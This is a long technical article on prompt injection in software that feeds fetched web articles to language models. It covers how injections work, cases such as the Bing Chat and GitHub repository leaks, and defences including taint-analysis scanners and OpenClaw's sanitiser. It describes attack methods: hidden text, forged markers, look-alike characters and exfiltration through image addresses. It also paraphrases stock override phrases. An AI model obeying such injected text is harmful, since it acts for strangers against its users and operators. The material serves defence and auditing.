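# Prompt injection in software that processes articles with language models: security audits, input sanitisation and its limits

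## How text in an article becomes an instruction to the model

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user gave. The name dates from September 2022, when Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described a trick that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a line of English into French. The line was an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

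Goodside was attacking his own prompt, so he harmed nobody. The risk arises when a stranger writes the text. News digests, CV sorters and browser sidebars all fetch a document, extract its text, place the text in a prompt and use the model's answer. Such software is an *article pipeline*. It reads *untrusted content*, which is any text that someone other than the operator or user could have written or altered. On a newspaper's page, this includes both the reporter's paragraphs and the readers' comments.

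### A small article pipeline

Ten lines of Python are enough for a working example.

```python
def process(url):
    html = requests.get(url).text
    text = BeautifulSoup(html, "html.parser").get_text()
    prompt = "Summarise this article and tag it. Reply in JSON.\n\n" + text  # <-- the flaw
    answer = call_model(prompt)
    record = json.loads(answer)
    db.execute(
        "INSERT INTO articles (url, summary, tags) VALUES (?, ?, ?)",
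        (url, record["summary"], json.dumps(record["tags"])),
    )
```

The function downloads the page, strips the HTML tags, puts a request in front of the remaining text and sends both to the model. It then reads the answer as JSON (a standard text format for named fields) and stores a summary and some tags. The text extractor ignores the page's styling, so the model also receives text that readers can't see, such as a paragraph in white letters on a white background.

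The flaw is in the marked line, which joins the operator's nine words and perhaps three thousand words by a stranger into a single string. After that, the program has no record of where the request ends and the article begins. If the article contains a sentence asking any model that reads it for a flattering summary, the model receives two requests, and nothing in the code determines which one it should follow.

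### One sequence of tokens

The obvious fix is to send the request and the article as separate messages. Most model interfaces allow this by labelling each message with a role, such as *system* for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for the person asking, or *tool* for material a program has fetched.

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used model library, the software joins the separate messages into one sequence of tokens (the numbered word fragments that a model reads and writes) before the model reads them, and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. These markers are a convention that each model learns in training, and they differ even between two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

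OpenAI's documentation for its open gpt-oss models lists five roles, which the model is supposed to rank when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and, last, tool. Text fetched by a tool is still in the same token sequence as the operator's instructions, between markers of the same kind. The marker that opens each message is also a token in that sequence, number 200006.

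Training does make models respond to the markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked agents (models that can use tools) to summarise a web page containing a hidden, plainly worded command to upload a secret file. The command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. But a model uses a marker only as evidence of how to treat the text, whereas an operating system checks a file's permissions whatever the file contains.

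Several experiments have tested how models handle conflicting instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025) set system instructions against user instructions in six models and found that no way of separating the two reliably made the models put system instructions first. Even when the prompt explicitly stated the priority, GPT-4o, the best model on simple instructions, obeyed it 63.8% of the time on average. Newer models have replaced those six, but the problem remains. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) reported on nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its role and the label that named its source. The conflicts were harmless, such as an operator asking for field names in one style of capitals and a tool result asking for another.

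Laddha and colleagues found that when two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first in between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in two separate messages, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. The example pipeline puts the request first, in the same message as the article, which is the arrangement that favoured the first line most. Moving the article into a later message of its own could therefore, on some models, make an instruction in the article more likely to be followed. The tests used single lines, so how far this holds for a long document is a guess. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file to write, every model in every setting followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system or developer message than when the same words were at the start of a labelled user message. By a keyword count,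 at most 2.92% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it, so a pipeline that has followed the article instead of the operator will probably store its result without any sign of trouble.

Nobody in that study was trying to make an attack succeed, and it tested no closed commercial models, so the figures don't predict an attack's success. They do show that order and message boundaries can affect the outcome as much as rank does.

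Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity while it read identical passages inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed real users' chatbot messages inside tool markers. Across four models, the probes still assigned a probability of 76 to 88% to the messages being user text, and at most 20% to their being tool text. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent that was summarising a web page, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised them, and must learn each new phrasing separately. They probed models of 20 to 120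 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may differ.

Better markers would not remove a further difficulty. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) observes that the same words can be instruction or data depending on context. When a user asks for a summary of some emails, a request inside one of them is something to report. A recipe consists almost entirely of commands, and a good summary repeats them. An article about prompt injection may quote an attack in full. The pipeline has to pass all of this to the model as subject matter, and the model has to avoid acting on any of it.

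### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model's prompt, as Goodside did. In *indirect* prompt injection, the text arrives inside content that the model has to process, such as a web page, and the attacker doesn't need access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second term. The user of the example pipeline supplies only an address, so an injection there is nearly always indirect, and the user is its victim.

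Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let the assistant read whatever page the user had open. They wrote instructions into the HTML comments of a local page, where no reader would see them, and the assistant followed them. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed in a known attack, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page, because the filter checked only what users typed. In one demonstration, the injected text told the model to summarise search results wrongly without specifying the errors, and the model made up its own. Greshake and colleagues listed automated data-processing pipelines that run with little oversight among the likely targets.

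They also drew a comparison with ordinary computing. Once a model retrieves documents, they argued, *processing* untrusted text becomes analogous to *executing* untrusted code.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is a similar, older problem, which the last statement of the example pipeline avoids. SQL is the language programs use to communicate with databases. If the programmer had built that statement by joining strings, as the marked line builds the prompt, a summary containing a well-placed quotation mark and a few words of SQL could have altered or emptied the database. The question marks prevent this by making the statement a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command and the values separately and the database treats the values as data, whatever characters they contain.

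A prompt has no equivalent of the question-mark placeholders that separate data from commands in a parameterised SQL query. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why this matters in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and data by different mechanisms, so a programmer can keep them separate. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", because the model predicts what probably comes next from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Training models to prioritise instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the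 underlying technology lacks.

Willison had reached much the same conclusion within days of naming the flaw. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He still uses the comparison, and in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* he explains a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by the fact that "everything is concatenated together", as in classic SQL injection. David C calls the comparison dangerous, but the two disagree less than this suggests, because Willison is discussing the cause and David C the remedy. David C worries that experienced web developers will hear "injection", look for an equivalent of SQL's question-mark placeholder, and believe a vendor who claims to sell one.

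David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*, which is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit the consequences. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

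### What the output can reach

The effect of an injected instruction depends on how the software uses the model's output. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), by the research team at the software security company JFrog, names two cases. In *isolated* prompt injection, nothing acts on the output, so the damage stays within the generated text. In *integrated* prompt injection, the software uses the output to execute commands or make a decision.

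JFrog's own example, the Python library Vanna.AI, is unusually integrated. It turns a plain-English question into a database query and, by default, charts the result. A model writes the code for the chart, and the library passed that code to Python's `exec` function, which runs whatever it receives. JFrog's researchers traced the user's question through the source code to `exec`. Taint analysis automates this kind of tracing, from the source where untrusted content enters a program to the sink where it could do harm. The researchers found a question whose wording survived the first model call and steered the second, which let them run Python code of their choice. The maintainer responded with a hardening guide, which leaves the precautions to each developer using the library.

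The example pipeline looks isolated by comparison, because the worst its summary can do is be false. Drawing on security tests at the consultancy WithSecure, Capitella reports in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* that the risk is often fairly low when a chatbot holds no confidential data and controls nothing, because only the attacker sees the output he has forced. That argument does not apply to an article pipeline, where the attacker is a third party and the false summary goes to readers who trust it and may never open the original.

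The parameterised query guarantees that the database stores the tags safely as text, but not that they are true. If other code uses the tags to decide which articles to promote or which supplier to flag, a stranger's sentence can influence those decisions, and the injection is then integrated by JFrog's definition. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring system to approve him.

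A stored summary can also reach another model. Capitella built a sample workout planner in which one model call produced a plan as JSON and a second described the plan in prose. An injection made the first call add a field to the JSON that contained instructions for the second. The example pipeline would drop such a field because it reads only `summary` and `tags`, but the summary is free text and can itself contain instructions. If a model later combines the stored summaries into a weekly digest, an instruction from Monday's article can still affect it on Friday. Greshake and colleagues showed the same persistence with a model that kept notes. After they reset the session, the model read its notes and the injection took effect again.

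The damage is greatest where the model can act with the user's accounts. Willison describes a May 2025 case involving the code-hosting site GitHub and its official connector for language models. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner filed an issue in a public repository. When the user asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent published the names of the user's private repositories. Browser assistants such as Perplexity's Comet raise the same danger on every site where the user is logged in. David C suggests estimating the harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools.

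A small change can be enough to raise the damage from one grade to the next. Capitella also got the planner's model to insert an image into its answer, with the user's profile encoded in the image's address. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent the profile to the attacker's server, so the attack needed no tool. The prompt in the example pipeline contains nothing private that could leak this way, but it would if someone added the reader's interests to personalise the summaries.

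### Four defences on the incoming text

Developers can intervene before the model sees the article, in or just above the marked line. *Sanitisation* means removing or changing parts of untrusted content at that point. Four defences operate there:

- Removal of hidden text deletes what the software would extract from a document but a human reader does not see, such as the white paragraph on a white page.
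- Normalisation converts different encodings of the same text to one standard form, so that a word spelt with look-alike characters becomes the ordinary word again.
- Wrapping places markers and a warning around the article so that the model can tell it from instructions, which David C expects to make injection harder without stopping it.
- Detection runs the text past a pattern list or a trained classifier that labels it as containing an injection or not; David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

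## Searching source code for the flaw: CodeQL and TaintP2X

The marked line in the example pipeline is easy to spot in ten lines of Python. In a real product, one file may fetch the page, another clean it and a third call the model, and no single line looks wrong. Taint analysis automatically traces the text from file to file. It doesn't require running the program, so an auditor can use it before the product works well enough to attack.

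The analyser needs a list of sources, a list of sinks and a set of rules for how data moves between them. Here is the example pipeline again, shortened, with the result for each line:

```python
def process(url):
    html = requests.get(url).text                  # source: a stranger's text enters
    text = BeautifulSoup(html, "html.parser").get_text()   # tainted
    prompt = "Summarise this article ..." + text   # tainted
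    answer = call_model(prompt)                    # sink; the answer is a new source
    record = json.loads(answer)                    # tainted
    db.execute("INSERT ...", (url, record["summary"], ...))  # tainted values, fixed command
```

The first line brings in data from outside, so the analyser marks `html` as tainted. For a common text-extraction library, the analyser has a *summary*, a record of which inputs affect the result. Here the result depends on the HTML, so `text` is tainted too. A joined string is tainted if any part of it is, so combining `text` with the operator's nine words leaves `prompt` tainted. When `prompt` reaches the model call, the analyser reports the whole path.

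The trace can start again from the model's answer, because the article influenced that answer. The taint passes through `json.loads` into `record` and on to the database. The parameterised query makes it harmless there, so a well-written rule for SQL injection reports nothing. If the code built the query by joining strings, the same rule would report a second flaw, SQL injection through the model's answer.

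A path can also end early at a *barrier*, a function or check that, according to the analyser's rules, makes the data safe for a given sink. Escaping functions do this for SQL, but it is much harder to name a barrier for a prompt.

### What CodeQL's queries flag

CodeQL is the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, and each of its checks is a query that specifies sources, sinks and barriers. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1* (2026) added an experimental Python query, `py/prompt-injection`, and models of OpenAI's `openai` and `agents` libraries. The query looks for remote users' input flowing into prompts built with those libraries. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) added `js/system-prompt-injection` for JavaScript and TypeScript. That query is in the default suite, so projects that use code scanning don't have to enable it separately.

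Both queries are labelled CWE-1427, a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. It refers to improper neutralisation of input used to prompt a language model.

The sinks of the JavaScript query are the places where an operator's instructions normally go. They include system and developer messages, the descriptions of an agent's tools, and messages in the assistant role, which are supposed to hold the model's own earlier replies. GitHub's help page, *System prompt injection*, gives the example of a web application that takes a `persona` parameter from the request and adds it to the system message. GitHub suggests either checking the value against a fixed list (pirate, teacher, poet) or moving it into a message with the user role.

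The fixed list blocks injection because an attacker who can only choose between three words can't write an instruction, but an article can't be on such a list. The other remedy, moving the text, makes the alert disappear, but the same text still reaches the same model. This remedy relies on GitHub's statement that the model then "treats it as user content instead of as a trusted instruction", which is firmer than the results of *Control Illusion* support.

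A contributor who signs as BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, proposed separate queries for text that reaches the system prompt and text that reaches a user message. The help text for the second query, `js/user-prompt-injection`, lists indirect prompt injection among its concerns. But developers often intend user text to appear in a user message, so BazookaMusic rated the query's precision as low, which keeps it out of the standard suites. The example pipeline sends everything as one string, and if `call_model` puts that string in a user message, the default query won't flag it. The default query also won't flag text sent through OpenAI's legacy completions call, which takes a single prompt without roles, because GitHub moved that call from the system-prompt sinks to the user-prompt sinks in version 2.26.0.

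The two queries also differ in what they treat as a barrier. OpenAI publishes a guardrails library that screens a prompt before the main model receives it. BazookaMusic's user-prompt query treats a client from that library as safe, although BazookaMusic acknowledges that the client could be misconfigured or might not cover a particular attack. The system-prompt query does not treat the client as safe, on the grounds that such screening is non-deterministic and user text should not be in a system prompt anyway.

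GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes how teams have been able to add their own barriers since April, by declaring that a function's output counts as sanitised for a given kind of flaw. A team could declare this of a function that strips hidden text from web pages. CodeQL would then stop raising alerts of that kind about text that passes through the function, even if the function missed something, because CodeQL accepts the declaration without testing it.

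### Fetched pages and request parameters

GitHub's examples all begin with a parameter in a web request. In an article pipeline, the attacker's text arrives in a fetched page, so an auditor has to know whether the scanner treats fetched pages as a source.

By default, CodeQL's prompt injection query for JavaScript and TypeScript probably treats a web address typed in by a visitor as untrusted, but not the text of the page fetched from it. The first version of the query's code, in *Add prompt injection detection (CWE-1427) for OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google GenAI SDKs* (BazookaMusic, 2026), takes its sources from whichever *threat models*, or categories of untrusted data, are active in a project. Data returned by an outgoing HTTP request belongs to GitHub's `response` threat model, which a project must enable through the advanced setup. The source rule may have changed before release.

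The evidence for Python is indirect. In June, BazookaMusic (2026) proposed in *Prompt injection detection for python* to replace the experimental query with Python versions of the two JavaScript ones. The proposal was still open in mid-July. BazookaMusic ran the new queries on open-source projects that use model libraries and got 86 alerts. The alerts' sources were web request bodies, webhook payloads (data another service sends automatically) and text boxes in demonstration apps, and none was a page the program had fetched.

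One of the flagged projects is NewsBlur, a feed reader. Its three alerts all concern fields that a user submits, not the text of the feeds. One such field is the criterion a model should use to classify text, which goes into the system prompt after only a length check. The alert closest to an article pipeline came from PostHog, an analytics product that stores transcripts of voice interviews and later puts them in a prompt for a model. The interviewee is a third party who can say anything, and CodeQL traced the interviewee's words through the database.

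BazookaMusic had Anthropic's Opus model check every alert against the source code. Opus classified 84 as true and one as a real path with a validator that CodeQL doesn't recognise. The last was a mistake, because CodeQL had confused two unrelated classes that were both called `GPT`. The resulting precision of 98.8% depends on a language model's judgement, and it counts an alert as true if untrusted data reached a prompt, even where the developer intended that. 38 of the alerts came from one repository of copied demonstration apps whose whole purpose is to let users type questions to a model. The figure is good evidence that CodeQL traces data correctly, but almost no evidence of how many of the 86 paths would let someone do harm.

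An auditor can check whether a given version and configuration of the scanner detects this flaw by running it on the ten-line example first. If it raises no alert there, a clean result on the product is no evidence that the product is free of the flaw.

### Following the answer into dangerous operations

Untrusted text that reaches the model does the most damage when the program then passes the model's output to a powerful function or system. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) lists separate Python rules for prompt injection and for programs that process or display model output without validating it. The Common Weakness Enumeration also has a separate entry for unvalidated model output, CWE-1426.

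*TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, describes a tool they built for that half. The tool's sources are model answers, and its 236 sinks are functions that run code or shell commands, query databases, read or write files, or make network requests.

The tool first looks for calls to a model, using a list of 97 functions from model vendors and from libraries that wrap them. Developers often write their own wrappers, like `call_model` in the example, so the tool uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to examine the code around each known call and classify whether the surrounding function is also a source. Pysa, an existing analyser for Python, then traces taint forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps the functions where the two traces meet. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 discards paths whose prompt is entirely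 hard-coded, since no attacker can influence those, and paths where it classifies a check along the way as neutralising the data. It keeps paths whose prompt contains a function parameter or other changing data, which would include an article.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. Two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, found 17 and 7, although they couldn't analyse many of the cases. All three tools found the set's two code-injection flaws in Vanna.AI, the library whose path to `exec` JFrog's researchers had traced by hand.

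He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 public GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars each. They report 101 taint paths in 75 projects. Of these paths, 74 end in running code or commands, 15 in file access, 9 in network requests to an address the model chose, 2 in sending email and 1 in a database query. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 7 vulnerabilities and fixed 5 of them, but had neither confirmed nor rejected most of the 101 paths.

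The false positives are easier to see in a separate experiment on the same repositories, in which He and colleagues switched parts of the tool on and off:

| Configuration | Paths reported | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint tracing only | 218 | 79 | 139 |
| With recognition of developers' wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| With both language-model pruning steps as well | 114 | 78 | 36 |

Pruning removed most of the false alarms, but nearly a third of the remaining alerts were still false. It also reduced the number of real paths found by 17, although the paper lists only 4 as missed. The headline figure of 101 matches neither the 114 paths reported nor the 78 judged real. The order of magnitude is probably right, but the exact precision is doubtful.

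Even a perfect version of TaintP2X would find nothing in the example pipeline. The pipeline passes the model's answer to a parameterised query and then shows it to readers. A false summary could mislead those readers, but no list of sinks includes them.

### Why data-flow rules fail at the model call

Treating every model answer as tainted is crude. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* why analysers have had no better option. To carry taint through a function, an analyser needs a summary of that function, either derived from its code or written by hand. No code specifies what a model does with its input. Depending on the request, the model may copy an article word for word, reduce it to a score out of five, or ignore it. Without a summary, the analyser must assume either that everything in the prompt affects the answer or that nothing does. Xu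 and colleagues report that CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, never mark a model's return value as a source, so they lose track of any flow through the model.

Their replacement, PRISM, describes a call as *o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ]), where *T* is the prompt template, each *p* is a value that the program inserts, *M* is the model and *o* its output. Each inserted value gets one or more of 25 labels for what becomes of it, such as translation, summary, yes-or-no decision or shell command. Four labels mean that the content doesn't show up in the output: the model ignored it, lacked context, lacked a capability or refused. If *N* is the set of those four and *L*(*p*) the set of labels on *p*, then

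*p* reaches the output exactly when *L*(*p*) ⊄ *N*,

and the output is tainted if at least one value is both tainted and able to reach it. In the example pipeline, the article would carry labels for summarising, for assigning categories and for answering in JSON. None of them is in *N*, so `answer` is tainted.

Three language models assigned the labels to 8,119 pairs of inserted value and output from real Python programs, and agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement beyond chance). Only 7% of the inserted values were blocked entirely. For the test of taint analysis, human reviewers judged 353 combinations of an inserted value and a dangerous operation, and decided that an attacker's text could get from one to the other in 110 of them. Flagging everything therefore gave a precision of 31.2%. PRISM reached between 69.7% and 73.5%, and found 88.2% to 93.6% of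 the real paths, depending on which model traced the code after the call. (Xu and colleagues also count 17 false positives in their error analysis, where a precision of 72.5% would imply about 39.)

The same experiment tested language models as code reviewers on their own. Each model received the source code, the prompt template, a sample output, the inserted value and the location of the dangerous operation, and had to determine whether an attacker's text could travel from the inserted value to that operation. GPT-5.5 found 39.1% of the real paths, Claude Opus 4.8 found 44.5%, Qwen-3.7+ 53.9% and DeepSeek-v4 68.2%. Between 30% and 42% of the paths they reported were false. Auditing a repository is harder than this test, because the model must also find the inserted value and the dangerous operation itself. Newer models may do better.

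Within PRISM, GPT-5.5 found 93.6% of the paths, up from 39.1% without it. The improvement must come from the narrower question, because the labels can only change a yes to a no. GPT-5.5 no longer had to guess what the model call does and only traced what the program does with the result. Narrowing the question this way is useful for anyone who reviews code with a language model, even without the 25 labels.

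PRISM has a particular weakness with prompt injection, because its labels describe how a model treats ordinary input. Xu and colleagues produced the outputs by filling each template with a plausible value, whereas an attacker uses an injection to try to make the model treat its input differently. In 4 of 30 combinations where the value had the label for ignored text, the reviewers found that an attacker's text could still reach the dangerous operation.

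For values that the model summarised, the count was 0 out of 11. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because programs seldom execute a summary. The test looked for dangerous operations such as running code and querying databases, so the result doesn't show that summaries are safe for the people who read them.

### What a scanner cannot decide

Almost every article pipeline contains the flagged path by design, because the product works by passing strangers' text to a model. A developer can't remove the path and keep the product, so the alert is correct but gives the developer little useful information. A private reading list and software that ranks job applicants would trigger the same alert. GitHub gives its JavaScript query a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and every alert from that query has the same score.

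The reviewer still has to find out who or what acts on the model's answer, what else is in the prompt, and which limits already exist. In one of the projects that BazookaMusic scanned, the only user text that could reach the system prompt was the name of a page layout. Another part of the program restricts that name to lower-case letters, digits and underscores or to a list of known layouts, so an attack is implausible even though the path exists. NewsBlur's 500-character limit on a classification criterion does not offer similar protection, because 500 characters is plenty for an instruction.

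Scanners can catch a disabled validator that a hurried human reader might miss. If somebody has commented out the line that calls the validator, a person who searches the code for "validate" still finds the function and may feel reassured. Taint analysis ignores the commented-out call and reports the unvalidated path. But if a sanitiser runs and catches too little, a tool that accepts it as a barrier will miss the paths it leaves open. A patient human can find them, as an audit of the AI assistant OpenClaw did.

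Whether an injection works also depends on the model, which the code may not specify. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt injection report in OpenClaw's repository, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked. The researchers credit the models' safety training with stopping the others. A scanner would have produced the same result for the same code whether the model was old or new. PRISM correctly distinguished the vulnerable version from the repaired one in all six cases, which is encouraging but a very small test.

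### A sample finding

An auditor might write up the flaw in the example pipeline as follows. The test string is a made-up word that does nothing wherever it ends up.

- Title: A fetched article can control the summary and tags that the pipeline stores for it.
- Location: `process()`, the line that joins the request and `text`. The untrusted content enters two lines earlier, at `requests.get`.
- Weakness: CWE-1427 for the prompt. CWE-1426 also applies, because the program stores the answer without checking it.
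- Reproduction: Put three copies of a short gardening article on a test server. Leave the first unchanged. In the second, mention the word "plumquartz" in passing. In the third, add a sentence asking any software that processes the page to include "plumquartz" among its tags. Run `process()` twenty times on each copy, since a model's answers vary, and count how often the word appears in the stored tags. The second copy shows how often the model picks up an odd word unprompted, so only the excess in the third is evidence of injection. Then repeat the third with the sentence in white on a white background, to find out whether the author could hide it from readers.
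- Severity: Medium. Anyone whose page the pipeline fetches can put false statements in front of the operator's readers, under the operator's name. He can't take over the database or steal data, because the query is parameterised, the prompt contains no secrets and the model has no tools. The rating rises to high if tags decide what the site promotes or whom it pays, or if a model with access to accounts later reads the summaries.
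- Remedy: Accept only tags from a fixed list, as in the code below. No such list is possible for the summary. Remove hidden text before building the prompt, display the summary as plain text beside a link to the original, and keep the model without tools. Moving the article to a separate message may help on some models and is not sufficient.
- Retest: Run the same pages again. The made-up word must now be absent from the tags in every run, because the filter works whatever the model answers. Then change the request in the third copy to ask for "sport", which is on the list and wrong for a gardening article, and count again. Repeat this second count after every change of model or prompt, since the filter does nothing to prevent a wrong choice from the list.

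```python
ALLOWED_TAGS = {"politics", "science", "sport", "gardening"}
tags = [t for t in record["tags"] if t in ALLOWED_TAGS]
```

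## Reading the code of a sanitiser: the audit of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer and connects a language model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The model can read web pages, mail and files, and it can run shell commands. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates OpenClaw's first release, under the name Clawdbot, to November 2025. By mid-February 2026 the project had more than 194,000 stars on GitHub.

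When a user asks OpenClaw to summarise a page, it works as an article pipeline, but an injection that succeeds there can reach the user's files and accounts. Its developers knew of the danger and wrote a sanitiser. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected* audits that sanitiser in version 2026.2.9, from February 2026, with some checks on 2026.2.12. Mint Security sells security services, so it gains from alarming findings, but it gives file names and line numbers in public code that anyone can look up.

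### What the wrapper does to a page

The central function puts a warning and a pair of markers around outside text. The original is in TypeScript. In Python, it amounts to this:

```python
def wrap(text, source):
    text = replace_forged_markers(text)   # the only change to the page itself
    return "\n".join([
        WARNING,
        START_MARKER,
        "Source: " + source,              # for mail, also sender and subject
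        "---",
        text,
        END_MARKER,
    ])
```

The warning labels the text as external and untrusted. It forbids the model to treat any of it as system instructions, or to run commands that the text mentions unless the user's own request calls for them. It then lists requests to ignore: deleting data, running system commands, changing behaviour, revealing sensitive information and messaging third parties. The list doesn't include false statements, and only the general ban covers an instruction in an article to summarise it flatteringly.

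The function changes only forged markers in the page. OpenClaw filters hidden text in separate code. An injection in plain English therefore reaches the model intact, and the defence depends on the model following the warning.

An attacker can forge a marker by copying the end marker into the middle of their page. The model might then treat everything after it as text from outside the wrapper, and therefore as trusted. OpenClaw searches the page for both markers, ignoring case, and replaces each one it finds with a notice.

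Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's scripts, includes a second, *full-width* set of Latin letters and signs for use in East Asian text. They look almost the same as the ordinary ones but have different numbers, so a simple search would miss a marker spelt with them. OpenClaw converts full-width letters and angle brackets to their ordinary forms before it looks for markers. It uses this normalisation only to find markers, and in version 2026.2.9 it didn't cover look-alikes from other scripts.

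The search also required the marker's exact punctuation, and Mint Security found that near-copies passed through unchanged. A language model doesn't require an exact match, and Mint Security argues that it may accept a near-copy as the real boundary. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't report how often any model did so.

The maintainers have since extended the search to more variants of the markers. *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers()* (pull request 35983) catches variants in spacing, and later code recognises many more look-alike brackets. Such repairs remain incomplete because there is no full list of the look-alike strings that a model might treat as markers.

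The last part of the sanitiser is a list of about a dozen patterns for stock injection phrases, such as a request to forget earlier instructions. When a pattern matches, the sanitiser logs the match but still passes the text to the model. Blocking the text would also stop honest news reports about prompt injection. The log can help someone investigate an attack afterwards.

HiddenLayer, another security vendor, describes a different kind of forgery in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw*. OpenClaw's system prompt contained control sequences, such as the tags that enclose a model's private reasoning, but OpenClaw did not filter them out of external text. An attacker could use these sequences to make their own text look like part of the model's reasoning.

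Role markers can be worse, because some self-hosted servers for open-weight models convert a typed-out role marker into the real control token. A web page could then open a genuine system message. According to *Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the wrapper now strips the role markers of the common open-weight model families. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering.

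### Spotlighting, the research behind wrapping

HiddenLayer classes OpenClaw's wrapper as a form of *spotlighting*, a term that comes from Microsoft. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, used it for three ways of making untrusted text recognisable to a model:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before the document and another after it.
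- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner".
- Encoding converts the whole document into another notation, such as base64, which represents any data as a string of letters, digits and a few signs. A capable model can read it.

With each method, the system prompt explains the marking and forbids the model to obey anything in the marked text.

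Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection that urged the model to reply with a single keyword and nothing else. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did exactly that. If it produced a proper summary and mentioned the keyword in passing, the attack had failed. These were the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its version of June 2023, when it summarised the documents:

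| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50 to 60% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Almost unchanged |
| Warning and delimiting | About half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | 3.1% |
| Encoding | 0.0% |

When the models answered questions about a document instead, attacks under datamarking succeeded 8.0% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% against GPT-4. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse because it often misread base64, but GPT-4 still performed well on most tests.

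OpenClaw's wrapper uses delimiting with a long warning added. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiting in practice, because an attacker who knows the delimiters can write them himself. They thought a defender should assume that the whole system prompt has leaked. OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can read the wrapper without a leak.

Their answer was to change the marker for every request. If it consists of *k* characters drawn at random from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Later versions of OpenClaw follow this advice and put a random identifier of 16 characters in each pair of markers. But the formula gives only the probability of guessing the marker exactly. A program could reject an end marker whose identifier doesn't match, but OpenClaw leaves that check to the model, and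 the warning doesn't mention the identifiers.

The stronger methods also have gaps. A datamarking scheme that replaces spaces leaves an attack written without spaces unmarked, so Hines and colleagues recommend putting the marks at random points in the text. Attackers can also easily exploit some encodings. ROT13 shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so if an attacker writes an instruction in ROT13, the defence converts it into plain English.

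Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helped. Researchers working on Google's Gemini offered an explanation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They inserted a marker after every eight characters of an e-mail's sender, subject and body, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, the model wasn't learning where the untrusted text began and ended, as originally intended. Delimiters leave every word whole, so they would provide little of this benefit, which is consistent with Microsoft's figures.

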